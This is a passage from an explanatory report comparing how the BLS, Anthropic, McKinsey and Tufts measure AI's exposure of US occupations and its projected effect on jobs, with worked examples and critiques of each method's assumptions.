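Ranks also don't show how far apart the occupations' raw scores are. A difference of one percentage point can move an occupation past dozens of others if many have similar scores, but neighbours in the ranking may be far apart where scores are sparse. Two occupations on either side of a category boundary may therefore have different labels even though AI can do nearly the same share of their work.

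The low category is probably the most reliable. Nordqvist cites the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, which compared seven exposure measures and found strong agreement that plumbers have minimal exposure, but more disagreement about jobs near the top of the exposure range.

However, low exposure here means low exposure to software, as the categories are not designed to measure what robots can do. Most of the five sources cover only language models. BLS's research for the projections was broader and also considered image and video generation and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

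Robots are still much better at short tasks than at long ones. In a simulated test of 18 fairly short manipulation tasks, the best system succeeded 89.4 percent of the time, according to figures Nordqvist takes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. In a 2025 competition with longer household tasks in simulated homes, the leading team completed only 12.4 percent of the full tasks. If robots improve quickly at longer tasks, cleaners could become much more exposed to automation, and a ranking based on language models would not show it.

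### Limits that BLS acknowledges

The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines low exposure partly as a poor match with the "current capabilities" of AI models, even though its theoretical sources extend only to mid-2023 and Felten's data date from 2020.

The observed sources are newer, with Claude records from 2025, but they only partly make up for this. Anthropic counts a task only if the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues show that AI could speed it up, so new use of Claude in 2025 for a task that scored 0 in those ratings would not raise the occupation's score.

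The observed sources also do not directly show whether people in an occupation use AI at work. When a small-business owner asks Claude to draft a contract, the conversation may count as evidence about lawyers, although no lawyer took part. BLS adds that the records may overrepresent early adopters of particular models, and that results depend on which language model researchers used for classification and how they worded the prompt.

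Even the extra weight that Anthropic gives to automated use is lost in the final category, which does not separate automation from augmentation.

The assumption that tasks are independent also affects the ranking. Two occupations can have the same rank even if the exposed tasks are paperwork in one and the main service in the other. If the ranking is used to predict where AI will change staffing, it may therefore place occupations whose exposed tasks are peripheral too high.

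### What an old ranking can still do

Old exposure ranks can still be correct when the figures behind them are out of date. If three occupations had exposure of 20, 40 and 60 percent in 2023 and now have 30, 60 and 90 percent, their order is the same, and a student would still be right to expect more AI in the third than in the first. Uneven progress in AI may change the order of occupations with similar exposure, but even fairly uneven progress should not reverse large differences, such as that between firefighters and web developers.

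A rough ranking of occupations by exposure is also enough for some kinds of monitoring. California's Employment Development Department plans to combine the state's employment data with exposure measures like the BLS categories. In July 2026, the department and the California Policy Lab launched a tracker that follows unemployment claims by the exposure level of workers' occupations. If claims rose faster among the most exposed workers, the state would have a reason to investigate, even if the exposure scores understated what AI can do. It would still have to rule out other causes, such as a downturn in an industry that employs many of those workers.

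A ranking cannot measure AI's progress. If exposure in the three occupations rose instead to 70, 80 and 90 percent, their order would again be unchanged. BLS might still rate the least exposed workers' exposure as low, even though AI could now help with most of their tasks instead of very few. A government that wanted to know how many people need retraining would need absolute figures.

The same problem would affect comparisons over time. If BLS repeats the exercise, an occupation could drop from very high to high even as AI becomes able to do more of its work, because other occupations have overtaken it. BLS plans to release its next employment projections in 2027 but has not given a date for new exposure categories.

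## Anthropic's measure of tasks done with Claude

Anthropic's measure, which the company calls observed exposure, is one of the two sources on actual AI use behind the BLS categories. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built it in *Labor market impacts of AI* to show which tasks people already hand over to Claude at work, among those that AI could speed up. They present it as a measure of displacement risk, although the underlying data record how people use Claude, not job losses.

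Massenkoff and McCrory start from the poor record of earlier forecasts. One prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring because the work could be done abroad, yet most of those jobs grew at a healthy rate over the next decade.

Massenkoff and McCrory see a similar gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Eloundou and colleagues gave their top score to authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed this up, but they had not seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result can all stop people from using AI for a task. If people regularly use Claude for a task at work, some of them must have got past those obstacles, so recorded use should give an earlier sign of disruption than a rating of what AI could do.

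### How Anthropic matches use to tasks

The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets launched to track AI's effects on work. The first report used what Anthropic described as millions of anonymised conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer service. Later editions added traffic from the application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) describes this traffic as mostly business use.

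*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) explains that software assigns each conversation to the O*NET task description closest to it. Some O*NET tasks are nearly identical, so the software could easily assign every relevant conversation to one and none to the other. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore split the count between tasks with very similar meanings.

Researchers can check the results more easily than they can check OpenAI's groups, because Anthropic publishes its scores for individual tasks and occupations.

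### From tasks to a score

Massenkoff and McCrory combine Claude usage data from August and November 2025 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They count a task as covered if Eloundou and colleagues scored it 0.5 or 1 and the usage data show enough work-related use of Claude for it.

The feasibility test excludes little of what people do with Claude. In earlier Index data, 68 percent of use was for tasks scored 1, 29 percent for tasks scored 0.5 and 3 percent for tasks scored 0. Most of the difference between theoretical and observed exposure must therefore come from the usage test and the weights that follow.

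A covered task gets full weight if its use is fully automated and half weight if it is augmentative. Anthropic classes a conversation as automated when the user hands over the task with little or no further input, for example by telling Claude to translate a document. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual also counts as automated. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the tasks, weighting each by the share of working time it takes. Written out, their description amounts to:

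observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × covered × weight)

"Covered" is 1 if the task passes both tests and 0 otherwise. The weight is 1 for automated use and 0.5 for augmentative use, and a task that people do with Claude in both ways would presumably fall in between. The calculation for an invented occupation looks like this:

| Task | Share of working time | Covered | Weight | Contribution |
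|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter figures from invoices | 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Draft letters to suppliers | 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Receive deliveries | 20% | 0 | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 65% |

Once people use Claude enough for a task, the task counts as covered for the whole occupation, even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand. A score of 65 percent therefore doesn't mean that Claude does 65 percent of the work. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, which compares AI exposure with working conditions, Yu (2026) warns that the measure is "not simply observed adoption".

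Coverage also doesn't measure how well Claude performs. In its January edition, Anthropic separately weighted covered tasks by Claude's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. It found that Claude was still proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. The March scores do not include this adjustment.

The time shares are another weak point because, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, they came from a language model. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) tested replacing weights based on O*NET's core and supplemental labels with its own time estimates. Online merchants dropped out of the 25 most exposed occupations, and training and development managers entered the list. The test used capability ratings, not Claude's records, but it suggests that the choice of time weights can move occupations across a cutoff when they are already near it.

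Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgement, including how much use is enough and how much more weight to give automation than augmentation. They tried many alternatives and report that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. However, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that exposure depends somewhat on how finely researchers divide the tasks.

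The percentages can change even when the ranking is stable. If augmentative use had full weight, the invented occupation would score 80 percent instead of 65. If Claude's users had drafted slightly fewer letters, so that the task missed the usage threshold, the score would be 50 percent.

### The most and least exposed occupations

Computer programmers score highest, at 74.5 percent, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1 percent and data entry keyers at 67.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Market research analysts and marketing specialists score above 60 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory also name financial analysts among the most exposed, and Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils AI Exposure Index, Putting Programmers at Highest Automation Risk* adds medical record specialists.

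Programmers rank first because people use Claude widely for coding. Customer service representatives also score high because Massenkoff and McCrory increasingly see the occupation's main tasks in API traffic. Data entry keyers score high mainly because people often use Claude to automate one task, reading source documents and entering the data.

The weights make it hard for an occupation to score as high as programmers do. An occupation in which people used Claude for every task, but only for help, would score 50 percent. To reach the programmers' 74.5 percent, automated use must account for at least 49 percent of the occupation's time-weighted tasks, even if people use Claude for help with all the rest. A programmer who tells Claude to write a function and then moves on to the next problem also counts as automating a task, so the score doesn't mean that half of a programmer's job has been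 automated.

Computer and mathematical occupations as a group have an observed exposure of 33 percent and a theoretical exposure of 94 percent. The group scores far below programmers because its score is an employment-weighted average that includes many occupations with lower coverage. Massenkoff and McCrory take the gap between 33 and 94 percent as evidence that AI is far from reaching its potential, and they expect observed exposure to rise as capabilities improve and adoption spreads.

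The gap is real, but part of it reflects Anthropic's weights rather than a lack of use, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Theoretical exposure gives a task full credit if a language model alone can halve the time it takes, even if a person stays closely involved. Observed exposure gives the same task only half credit when a person stays involved. If people used Claude for every feasible task in the group, but only for help, observed exposure would be at most 50 percent. Similarly, a score of 33 percent could mean that covered tasks take up anywhere from 33 to 66 percent of working time.

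To check the measure, Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with BLS's 2025 employment projections. Projected growth over the decade from 2024 to 2034 was on average 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 additional points of observed exposure. They call the relationship slight, but they found none when they used the 2023 ratings alone.

That comparison only slightly favours observed exposure over capability ratings. Those projections mostly extend past trends, so the measure may partly reflect which occupations were already declining before people could delegate work to chatbots. Agreement with a projection is also weaker evidence than agreement with later employment data.

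### Claude's users and the workforce

The people who use Claude differ from the US workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut find that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations and 52 percent of business traffic, but 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

Yin and Ogut rebuilt the measure and then adjusted it to match the occupational mix of the workforce. Before the adjustment, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) went with a difference of 0.70 percentage points in the growth projected by the BLS. The adjustment reduced that difference to 0.38 points, or by 45 percent. In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund, a ranking based on platform use would direct 39 percent of the money to occupations that a workforce-weighted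 ranking would not flag.

Yin and Ogut's version of the measure differs from Anthropic's because it multiplies the capability ratings by an occupation's share of conversations, so the score keeps rising as that share grows. In Anthropic's method, a task needs only enough use to pass the threshold, and further use doesn't raise its coverage. This helps explain how computer and mathematical work can generate so much of Claude's traffic and still score only 33 percent. Because the methods differ, the 45 percent reduction can't be applied directly to Anthropic's published scores.

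The threshold limits the bias towards coding but doesn't remove it. Programmers' tasks pass the threshold easily because so many of Claude's users write code. A task from an occupation whose workers seldom use Claude may not reach it, even if AI would help them just as much. So the bias is more likely to understate other occupations' scores than to overstate the programmers' score.

The measure uses only Anthropic's records, so it also misses work done with competitors' models. If a bank runs its call centre on one of those models, that use adds nothing to the score for customer service representatives. Massenkoff and McCrory note that their method could include other usage data, and records from ChatGPT could well produce a different ranking. The tests of alternative thresholds and weights can't rule this out, because they all used Claude data.

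### What a score of zero means

About 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. Their tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's work traffic to reach the threshold, though some of these workers may still use AI.

This can happen with cooking. Claude's users often ask for recipes, but in the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) classified more than 80 percent of conversations that produced recipes as personal. The measure excludes personal use, which makes sense for a parent planning dinner, but it could also exclude a restaurant cook's question if it looks like a home cook's.

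A threshold also turns small differences in use into large differences in score. Suppose a task needs 100 conversations to count. With 99 it contributes nothing, and with 100 it contributes at least half of its share of working time. Massenkoff and McCrory recognise this problem for tasks that closely resemble heavily used ones but are too rare for the Index's samples to pick up. Splitting counts between similar tasks helps if both then pass the threshold, but 150 conversations split equally between two tasks would leave both below 100.

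*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which calibrates an exposure index with Anthropic's task scores, treats these zeros as weak evidence. The calibration gives less weight to tasks that language models rate as exposed but that have no recorded use in Claude. Giving these tasks full weight would reduce the number of workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 by nearly four million, from 30.1 million to 26.2 million.

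Low scores for physical work are usually accurate for language models. Yu divided occupations into four equal groups by how dull, dirty or dangerous their working conditions are, and averaged Anthropic's task scores within each group. The average was 20.5 percent in the group with the fewest such conditions and 1.2 percent in the group with the most.

Like the BLS categories, the measure leaves out robots. In September, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed by that estimate. But robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, so the estimate doesn't suggest that these workers will soon be replaced.

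### Changes since March 2026

In the June edition, Anthropic changed how it collects usage data but did not revise the occupation scores. Earlier reports used seven-day samples, whereas the new system samples conversations continuously. Anthropic also separated API traffic from ordinary chats and from sessions in Cowork, a product in which Claude can work on its own for long periods. The company explained that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

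Continuous sampling should make future scores less dependent on what happened in a particular week. In 2026, for example, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample taken then would have made tax preparers' tasks look more common than they usually are.

The June edition also included a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents. They reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed exposure of their occupations suggests. The March scores may therefore be too low, but Anthropic notes that the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more, and that not everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks. Respondents also estimated what AI could do entirely on its own, rather than what people already use it for.

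In mid-November, Anthropic's page for exploring the Index listed 26 June as its last update. By late November, the company had added the robot index and a model of economic scenarios to its research, but it does not appear to have published new observed exposure scores. The current ranking therefore still reflects how people used Claude in August and November 2025.

When Anthropic updates the scores, some may rise without AI taking on any new tasks. In the June data, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth. A typical session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had one human prompt. If writers move from one product to the other, Anthropic may reclassify the same task from augmentation to automation, which would double the task's contribution to their occupation's score.

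## McKinsey's estimate of automatable work hours

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimates that technology already demonstrated could automate about 57 percent of US work hours. The estimate covers every kind of machine that could take over paid work, from office software to delivery robots. A measure limited to language models would miss some of these hours. Physical activities take up 35 percent of US work hours, and about 40 percent of workers spend more than half their time on them. Cooks, for example, score zero on Anthropic's measure, but McKinsey puts them among the workers whose jobs robots could mostly do.

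McKinsey counts hours because most occupations mix work that machines can do with work that they can't. A teacher, for example, marks homework and also notices from a pupil's face that an explanation has failed. Counting hours includes the marking in the automatable total without treating all of teaching as automatable. It also gives large occupations more weight than small ones, unlike the BLS count of 206 very highly exposed occupations.

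### How McKinsey arrives at 57 percent

Yee and colleagues use O*NET and BLS data to divide about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities. For each activity, they judge which capabilities a person needs and how good the person has to be at them. Some capabilities are physical, such as fine motor skills and mobility. Others are cognitive, such as language and logical reasoning, or social and emotional. Yee and colleagues then compare the required level with what technology has shown it can do, including in laboratories. If the technology is good enough, the hours that people spend on the activity count as automatable:

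technical automation potential = hours spent on activities that technology could perform ÷ all paid work hours

An activity that needs several capabilities presumably counts as automatable only if technology is good enough at all of them. Answering a routine billing question would probably count because it takes language and some reasoning, but calming an angry customer might not because it also takes emotional judgement.

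| Type of work | Machines could do it | Machines could not do it | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonphysical | 44% | 21% | 65% |
| Physical | 13% | 22% | 35% |
| Total | 57% | 43% | 100% |

McKinsey attributes the 44 percent to "agents" and the 13 percent to "robots". It uses "agent" for any software that automates nonphysical work, whether or not the software uses AI, and "robot" for any machine that automates physical work. The 44 percent is therefore not an estimate of what AI agents alone could do.

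By these figures, machines could do 68 percent of nonphysical work but only 37 percent of physical work. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, about twice McKinsey's share, but it includes tasks they can do only in limited settings. Social and emotional demands explain much of the work that machines could not do. They are present in just over half of those hours, compared with about a sixth of the hours that machines could do.

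McKinsey asks whether a machine could perform an activity as well as the job requires, which is a stricter standard than the time saving that Eloundou and colleagues look for. But a laboratory demonstration is enough to meet it, even if no employer can yet buy the machine. Yee and colleagues note that most humanoid robots run for only two to four hours per charge. Advanced, safe models cost $150,000 to $500,000 each, and the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale adoption.

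The 57 percent is also the lower of two estimates. It comes from what McKinsey calls the "late scenario" of expert opinion about technology, and the "early scenario" gives 65 percent. Both use 2024 as their base year. Software has improved since then, but the European edition of McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us*, published in May 2026, still gives 44 and 13 percent for the US, and it gives 44 and 14 percent for ten European countries.

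McKinsey uses activities as its unit of analysis. If it gives an activity the same capability requirements in every occupation, it will overlook differences between occupations that share the activity, such as casino cage workers and online merchants.

### Seven groups of occupations

Yee and colleagues sort occupations into seven groups according to how much of the work people, agents and robots could each do.

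| Group | Share of US workers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People-centric | 34% | Registered nurses, psychologists, firefighters |
| Agent-centric | 30% | Accountants, software developers, lawyers |
| People–agent | 21% | Sales representatives, secondary school teachers, HR specialists |
| Robot-centric | 8% | Stockers and order fillers, welders, cooks |
| People–agent–robot | 5% | Receptionists, medical assistants, correctional officers |
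| Agent–robot | 2% | Machine setters, bakers, library assistants |
| People–robot | Under 1% | Insulation workers, drywall installers |

The agent-centric, robot-centric and agent–robot groups have the highest automation potential and together include about 40 percent of workers, more than twice the share that OpenAI puts at high risk. One reason for the gap is that technical potential doesn't account for whether the law or the customer requires a person. All three agent-centric examples are in OpenAI's reorganize group, because somebody still has to take responsibility for a contract or software. Yee and colleagues agree that people will have to guide and check such work, but their grouping doesn't reflect this.

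The two frameworks also differ on talking therapies. McKinsey places psychologists in the people-centric group, where machines could do little of the work. OpenAI places mental-health counsellors, a neighbouring occupation, in the group that may grow with AI, which includes only jobs where people can use AI extensively. Both classifications could be right if AI can help therapists but can't replace them.

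Some of the placements are puzzling. Yee and colleagues describe the people–agent–robot group as typical of transportation, agriculture and food service, and say physical tasks take up about 43 percent of its hours. Yet their first example of the group is receptionists, who mostly answer calls, greet visitors and book appointments.

### Why 57 percent of hours is not 57 percent of jobs

In a hypothetical company, 100 employees each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. Technology could automate 57 percent of those hours, which is 2,280. If 57 employees did only automatable work and the other 43 did none, the company could in principle cut 57 jobs. But if all 100 spent 57 percent of their time on automatable work, automation alone would not eliminate any job. To cut staff, the company would have to combine the remaining 17 or so hours of each person's week into fewer jobs, which is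 difficult if one person is a nurse and another is an accountant in a different building.

The company also may not automate everything it could, and some automation will help employees without replacing them. The table shows the calculation with made-up rates.

| Step | Hours a week | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Current work | 4,000 | 100 |
| Technology could automate 57% | 2,280 | 57 |
| The company automates half of that | 1,140 | 28.5 |
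| 40% of the automated hours no longer need a person | 456 | 11.4 |
| Work left for people | 3,544 | 88.6 |
| Work left for people if business grows by 10% | 3,898 | 97.5 |

A technical potential to automate 57 percent of work hours leads to a loss of two or three jobs out of 100. The loss would be much larger with faster adoption and no growth, so the result depends mainly on the steps that follow the estimate of technical potential.

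Radiology shows that employment in an occupation can grow even as AI improves at its tasks. Yee and colleagues report that the number of US radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI was getting better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models for image analysis.

### From hours to jobs

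McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, September 2026) projected that automation could reduce US demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million full-time jobs over the next decade, while growth was expected to add more than 40 million.

The estimate of 36 million depends on how much work machines take over and how much of that work stops needing people. McKinsey published more detail on the second factor in November. Gioino (2026) reports in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers* that automation is most likely to replace people in tasks that are standardised, easy to check and low-stakes. McKinsey contrasts answering a routine billing question with adjusting a patient's medication dose. This distinction serves roughly the same purpose as human necessity in OpenAI's framework, but McKinsey applies it to types of work within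 a job and OpenAI to the whole occupation.

McKinsey expects human workers to lose 36 to 41 percent of the hours that automation takes over, depending on the racial group. In the rest, the technology supports a person who keeps doing the job. Gioino also reports that automation could reduce current work hours by 21 percent by 2035. That figure could cover all the hours that machines take over or only the hours that people lose, but the second reading fits McKinsey's other figures much better. McKinsey counts about 157 million US workers, and 21 percent of them is 33 million, close to the 36 million jobs. On the first reading, people would lose only about 8 percent of hours, or some 13 million jobs.

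If people lose 21 percent of current work hours, and those hours are about 38 percent of the hours machines take over, then machines take over about 55 percent of current hours by 2035. This agrees with Estrada (2026), who writes in *McKinsey* that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade.

Automating 55 percent of work hours by 2035 would be very fast. In 2025 Yee and colleagues put the technical limit at 57 percent and warned that adoption might take decades. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and in 2023 about four in five companies had not yet moved most of their software to the cloud. To reach 55 percent by 2035, employers would have to automate nearly all the hours that were technically automatable in 2024, or new technology would have to make many more hours automatable. The second is quite plausible given recent progress in AI, but it makes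 the 36 million a projection about future technology as well as adoption.

McKinsey's surveys suggest that employers tend to expect staff cuts sooner than they happen. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but a year later only 14 percent reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. In the 2026 survey, 39 percent expected cuts over the following year. Large cuts could still come by 2035, but the slow pace so far is a reason to doubt that timing.

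### Where the 40 million jobs come from

Ramírez and colleagues expect new demand for labour from three directions:

- An ageing population and rising living standards increase demand for work that is hard to automate, such as health care.
- The AI boom and the need to modernise infrastructure create jobs in construction and technology.
- AI leads to new kinds of work that nobody can yet describe, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

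The first is the easiest to defend because today's population already determines much of the demand for care in 2035. The last may well happen, but no one can check a number for it against an existing occupation.

Only about 11 million workers, or 7 percent of the total, would need to move to a new occupation. That is far fewer than 36 million because losses and gains often fall in the same occupation. Suppose automation removes 15 of every 100 jobs in one occupation and growth adds 30, so nobody has to leave. In another occupation, automation removes 25 jobs and growth adds 20, so five people have to move. Automation has taken over 40 jobs' worth of work across the two occupations, but only five workers need a new occupation.

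The estimate of 11 million moves ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how strongly it affects their demand for labour. In 2023 McKinsey forecast 12 million moves by 2030 (Gioino, 2026, *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*). The new estimate is slightly lower, even though it extends five years further and AI has become far more capable since 2023. The estimate therefore seems to depend less on what AI can do than on McKinsey's other assumptions.

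About 770,000 people a year would have to move to a different broad field, for example from retail to health care, or 7.7 million of the 11 million over ten years. In *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, Catlin (2026), who directs the McKinsey Global Institute, puts this at 3.6 times the historical rate. About as many people in the US made such moves each year between 2019 and 2022, but that surge was brief.

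The largest losses would be in office and administrative support, followed by retail and transportation. About 80 percent of current hours in office and administrative support could be automated. Much of the work in these fields is lower-paid. Health care, construction and management would grow most.

Ramírez and colleagues also assess whether displaced workers can move into those jobs. They judge each possible move by the demand for the new occupation, the overlap in skills, the pay and the time needed to get any legally required credentials. About one worker in seven has a direct path, with little retraining and no loss of income. Almost half face large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credential requirements. In Catlin's example, an administrative assistant already has the skills for about 58 percent of a project manager's work, but often can't get the job without a bachelor's degree and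 a professional certificate. A dishwasher has only about 20 percent of the skills that a home health aide needs.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

McKinsey's most reassuring result, that the US will have more jobs in 2035 than today, is also its most fragile, because the expected surplus of about five million jobs is the difference between two much larger and very uncertain numbers. The surplus would disappear if automation reduced demand for labour by 41 million jobs instead of 36 million, an increase of about 14 percent. That would happen if roughly 43 percent of automated hours stopped needing people instead of 38 percent. The upper end of McKinsey's projected range for occupational moves is almost three times the lower end, which suggests that errors of this size are well within what McKinsey considers possible.

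Outsiders can't easily test McKinsey's inputs because it does not appear to have published the capability scores for its 2,000 activities. It names a few examples for each of its seven groups, but a researcher who doubts that receptionists belong in the same group as medical assistants and correctional officers can't find out which activities put them there. By contrast, Anthropic publishes scores for individual tasks, and BLS publishes a category for each of 831 occupations.

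McKinsey also has a commercial reason to find widespread automation plausible, since it advises companies on adopting AI. Yee and colleagues tell business leaders that AI could unlock about $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 if companies redesign their workflows, which is the kind of project that consultants sell. The figure is the total pay for the hours that employers would automate in McKinsey's middle scenario. The average pay that Yee and colleagues give for each group implies a US wage bill of nearly $11 trillion, so employers in this scenario would automate about 27 percent of paid work, by value, within about five years.

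The McKinsey Global Institute says that no business or government commissions its work and that McKinsey's partners fund all of it. This protects the research from pressure by a particular client, but the firm still has a general commercial interest because its partners earn their money from clients. That interest alone doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, but it makes the unpublished scores a bigger problem than they would be for a statistical agency.

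Yee and colleagues say that the 57 percent figure is an estimate of technical potential, not a forecast of job losses, and they do not analyze whether the economy will create enough new jobs. Press reports that present the figure as lost jobs therefore misread it. McKinsey contributes to the confusion by captioning the agent-centric group "Future work done mostly by agents", which reads like a prediction about lawyers and accountants.

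The September estimates do concern numbers of jobs, so they need a different defence. Ramírez and colleagues describe them in a footnote as "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change". They also estimate that 6 to 16 million workers may need a new occupation, a range that is more informative than the 11 million in the headlines.

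## Tufts' projection of job losses

In March 2026, Tufts University's Digital Planet group projected in its American AI Jobs Risk Index that the US could lose about 9.3 million jobs to AI in the next two to five years. The projection covers only losses, while McKinsey compares the jobs that automation may remove over ten years with the jobs that growth may add.

Digital Planet argues that policymakers need an estimate of jobs lost because exposure measures only how much of a job AI can affect. A state that knows its software developers are highly exposed still doesn't know how many of them may claim unemployment benefits or need retraining. In the index, half of the projected losses fall in 26 occupations, so a retraining programme could start with those. The group also recommends wage insurance, which would top up the pay of displaced workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. Christina Filipovic,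 its head of research, told Jonas (2026), in *Massachusetts tops U.S. in AI job loss risk, Tufts report says*, that helping policymakers choose a course of action was one of the aims.

The argument is reasonable, but a number is more useful than a ranking only if it is roughly right, and Tufts' projection depends on a long chain of assumptions.

### Two separate scores

The index gives occupations an exposure score and a vulnerability score. The exposure score is a weighted average of three older sets of ratings. When all three are available, Eloundou and colleagues' ratings count for 46 percent, Brynjolfsson's for 36 percent and Felten's for 18 percent. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of scores that captures the most variation. This gives more weight to ratings that vary a lot and in step with the others, which are not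 necessarily accurate, though Digital Planet calls the method objective.

Digital Planet calculates an occupation's vulnerability, the share of its jobs projected to be lost, starting from records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The exposure score plays no part in the calculation, although Digital Planet's description of vulnerability as going "a step further" than exposure suggests that it does. Writers and authors are the most vulnerable occupation but are not among the 20 most exposed.

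### From chatbot use to automated tasks

Digital Planet first estimates how heavily people use AI to automate each of O*NET's broader work activities. For Claude, it counts US conversations about each task and keeps the share that Anthropic classed as automation. Copilot's records have no such label, but they show which activity the user was pursuing and which one the AI performed. The researchers score each activity on both measures and keep the lower score, reasoning that when AI automates a task, it performs the same activity the user is pursuing.

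The lower score can still overstate automation. Suppose users pursue an activity in a tenth of conversations, and Copilot performs it in a different tenth. If the two scores are equal, the activity gets a positive automation score even though Copilot didn't automate it in any conversation.

Digital Planet gives Claude and Copilot use equal weight, then divides the combined use by how often US workers do each activity. The result shows how heavily AI is used in one activity relative to another, but not what percentage of either activity AI has taken over. To get percentages, the researchers assume that AI already automates 25 percent of the most affected tasks, and they scale the rest in proportion. An activity with a twenty-fifth of the top activity's relative use therefore starts at 1 percent.

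The projection then moves every task 5 units along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, speeds up and levels off near 100 percent. The easiest way to follow this step is through odds, meaning the automated share of a task divided by the share that people still do:

future odds = current odds × e⁵ ≈ current odds × 148

A task that is 1 percent automated has odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.01. Multiplying by 148 gives odds of 1.5, or 60 percent. A task that is 10 percent automated has odds of 0.11, which become 16.5, or 94 percent. The most affected tasks go from 25 to 98 percent.

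An invented occupation, claims visitors who inspect damaged homes for an insurer, can illustrate this effect. The starting percentages below are also invented.

| Task | Times a year | Automated today | Automated after 5 units | Times a year left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect damaged homes | 260 | 0% | 0% | 260 |
| Write inspection reports | 260 | 5% | 89% | 30 |
| Search the insurer's records | 260 | 1% | 60% | 104 |
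| Translate claimants' letters | 104 | 10% | 94% | 6 |
| Total | 884 | | | 400 |

Tufts' Digital Planet weights tasks by how often workers do them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic weight them by time. Inspections take up half of a claims visitor's week but make up less than a third of the tasks done. The occupation loses 55 percent of its tasks when they are weighted by frequency, but the same automation would remove only 41 percent of the work if they were weighted by time. Frequency weights overstate the loss where AI takes over quick, frequent tasks and understate it where AI takes over slow ones.

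### From lost tasks to lost jobs

Tufts relies on economic history to convert lost tasks into lost jobs. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied how tasks, wages and employment changed in 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They argue that when automation removes a job's easy tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so wages rise but fewer people qualify, and that when it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job and wages fall.

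Their main example compares two occupations that computers transformed and that would have received similar exposure scores. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. Stock and inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their wage fell from about $14 to $12.

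Autor and Thompson also find that occupations that lose tasks tend to lose workers, whatever happens to expertise. Digital Planet takes both effects from one of their regressions, statistical fits that relate employment to changes in expertise and in the number of tasks. The regression that matches its description gives:

change in log employment = −0.589 × change in expertise + 1.296 × change in tasks

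Here expertise is measured in standard deviations and tasks as a fraction of the original total. For claims visitors, the change in tasks is −0.55. If expertise stayed the same, the formula would give a job loss of 51 percent. If instead the reports were the most demanding part of the job, and removing them lowered the required expertise by 0.2 standard deviations, more people could do the work and the projected loss would shrink to 45 percent.

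The final step reduces projected losses in physical jobs, because broad activities can group very different tasks. "Provide information or assistance to the public" covers both a proofreader writing headlines and a bailiff announcing the judge. Without a correction, automation of headline writing would add to the bailiff's projected loss. Digital Planet takes the highest of five O*NET ratings related to physical work, such as handling objects, operating vehicles and time spent not sitting. Depending on that rating, an occupation keeps all, two-thirds, one-third or none of its projected loss. Separately, the researchers set losses for legislators to zero.

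The description of this step appears to contain an error. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and Digital Planet says that subtracting 1 and dividing by 5 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. But the highest rating then becomes 0.8, whereas dividing by 4 would make it 1. As described, an occupation needs a rating above 4.75 to have no projected losses. Dividing by 4 would lower that threshold to 4.

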